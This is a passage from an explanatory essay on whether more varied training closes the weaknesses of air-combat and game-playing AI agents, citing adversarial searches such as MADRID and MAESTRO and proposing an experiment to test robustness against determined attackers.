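Historians dispute how much of this improvement came from training. By 1972 the Navy also had better missiles and better warnings of approaching aircraft, and the two services often fought in different areas against different types of enemy aircraft. American and Vietnamese records differ on some of the losses. The numbers are also small. A ratio of twelve to one could mean 24 victories and two losses, and counting two more losses as air combat would cut it to six to one. The history is consistent with the simulator experiment, but we can't tell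 from it how much varied practice helps.

A pilot's apparent inventiveness against an AI system may therefore come partly from such practice, and developers can try to give agents the same practice.

### Fewer surprises, or surprises that are harder to find

Most of these experiments suggest that more varied training helps agents handle new situations. Training on more levels helped the Procgen agents, more opponents helped the drones, and more aircraft helped the BVR policy, even on aircraft it had already trained on. But the experiments tested typical performance, and none included an opponent that searched for the agent's worst case.

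Suppose an agent has fought 1,000 opponents drawn at random from some population, each with one main tactic, and 30 of those tactics appeared only once. By a simple statistical estimate, the chance that the next opponent from the same population uses a tactic new to the agent is about 30/1,000, or 3%. Training against more opponents will usually reduce that figure. But a pilot who has studied the agent can choose an unseen tactic every time. The 3% also doesn't measure how many of the unseen tactics would work or how hard they are to find.

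One search for weaknesses supports the view that broader training still leaves gaps. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes using a search method called MADRID on TiZero, a strong agent that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's position, makes small changes to game situations, and keeps those in which TiZero does much worse than another policy would from the same position. Samvelyan reports that the search found varied weaknesses, including mistakes with the offside rule.

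An agent can also be weak against particular combinations of opponent and conditions. It may handle a certain opponent in clear weather and every other opponent in cloud, yet fail against that opponent in cloud. With 100 opponents and 100 sets of conditions, there are 10,000 pairs to practise, and adding 50 missile types makes 500,000 combinations. Samvelyan also describes MAESTRO, a training method that looks for the pairs of opponent and environment where the agent can improve most. The hardest pair may not include the opponent or the environment that is hardest on average, so developers who vary the two separately can miss it.

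Both views can be right if more varied training removes the common weaknesses first and leaves the ones that take longer to find. A pilot improvising in a single fight would then lose most of the advantage, while an air force that could study a captured or recorded agent for months might keep much of it. Training doesn't always remove weaknesses in that order, though. In the hovering drone case, a change meant to improve training left a weakness that anyone could have found.

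An experiment could test whether more varied training helps an air combat agent against both unfamiliar opponents and attackers who search for its weaknesses. Developers would train several copies of the agent for the same number of fights, but against 10, 100 or 1,000 styles of opponent. Each copy would then face styles kept out of training, as well as an attacker given a fixed number of practice fights to find a way to beat it. If the attacker's win rate fell as quickly as the unfamiliar opponents' as the number of training styles increased, variety would be removing the agent's weaknesses. If only the unfamiliar opponents won less often, the agent would still have weaknesses that a determined pilot could find.
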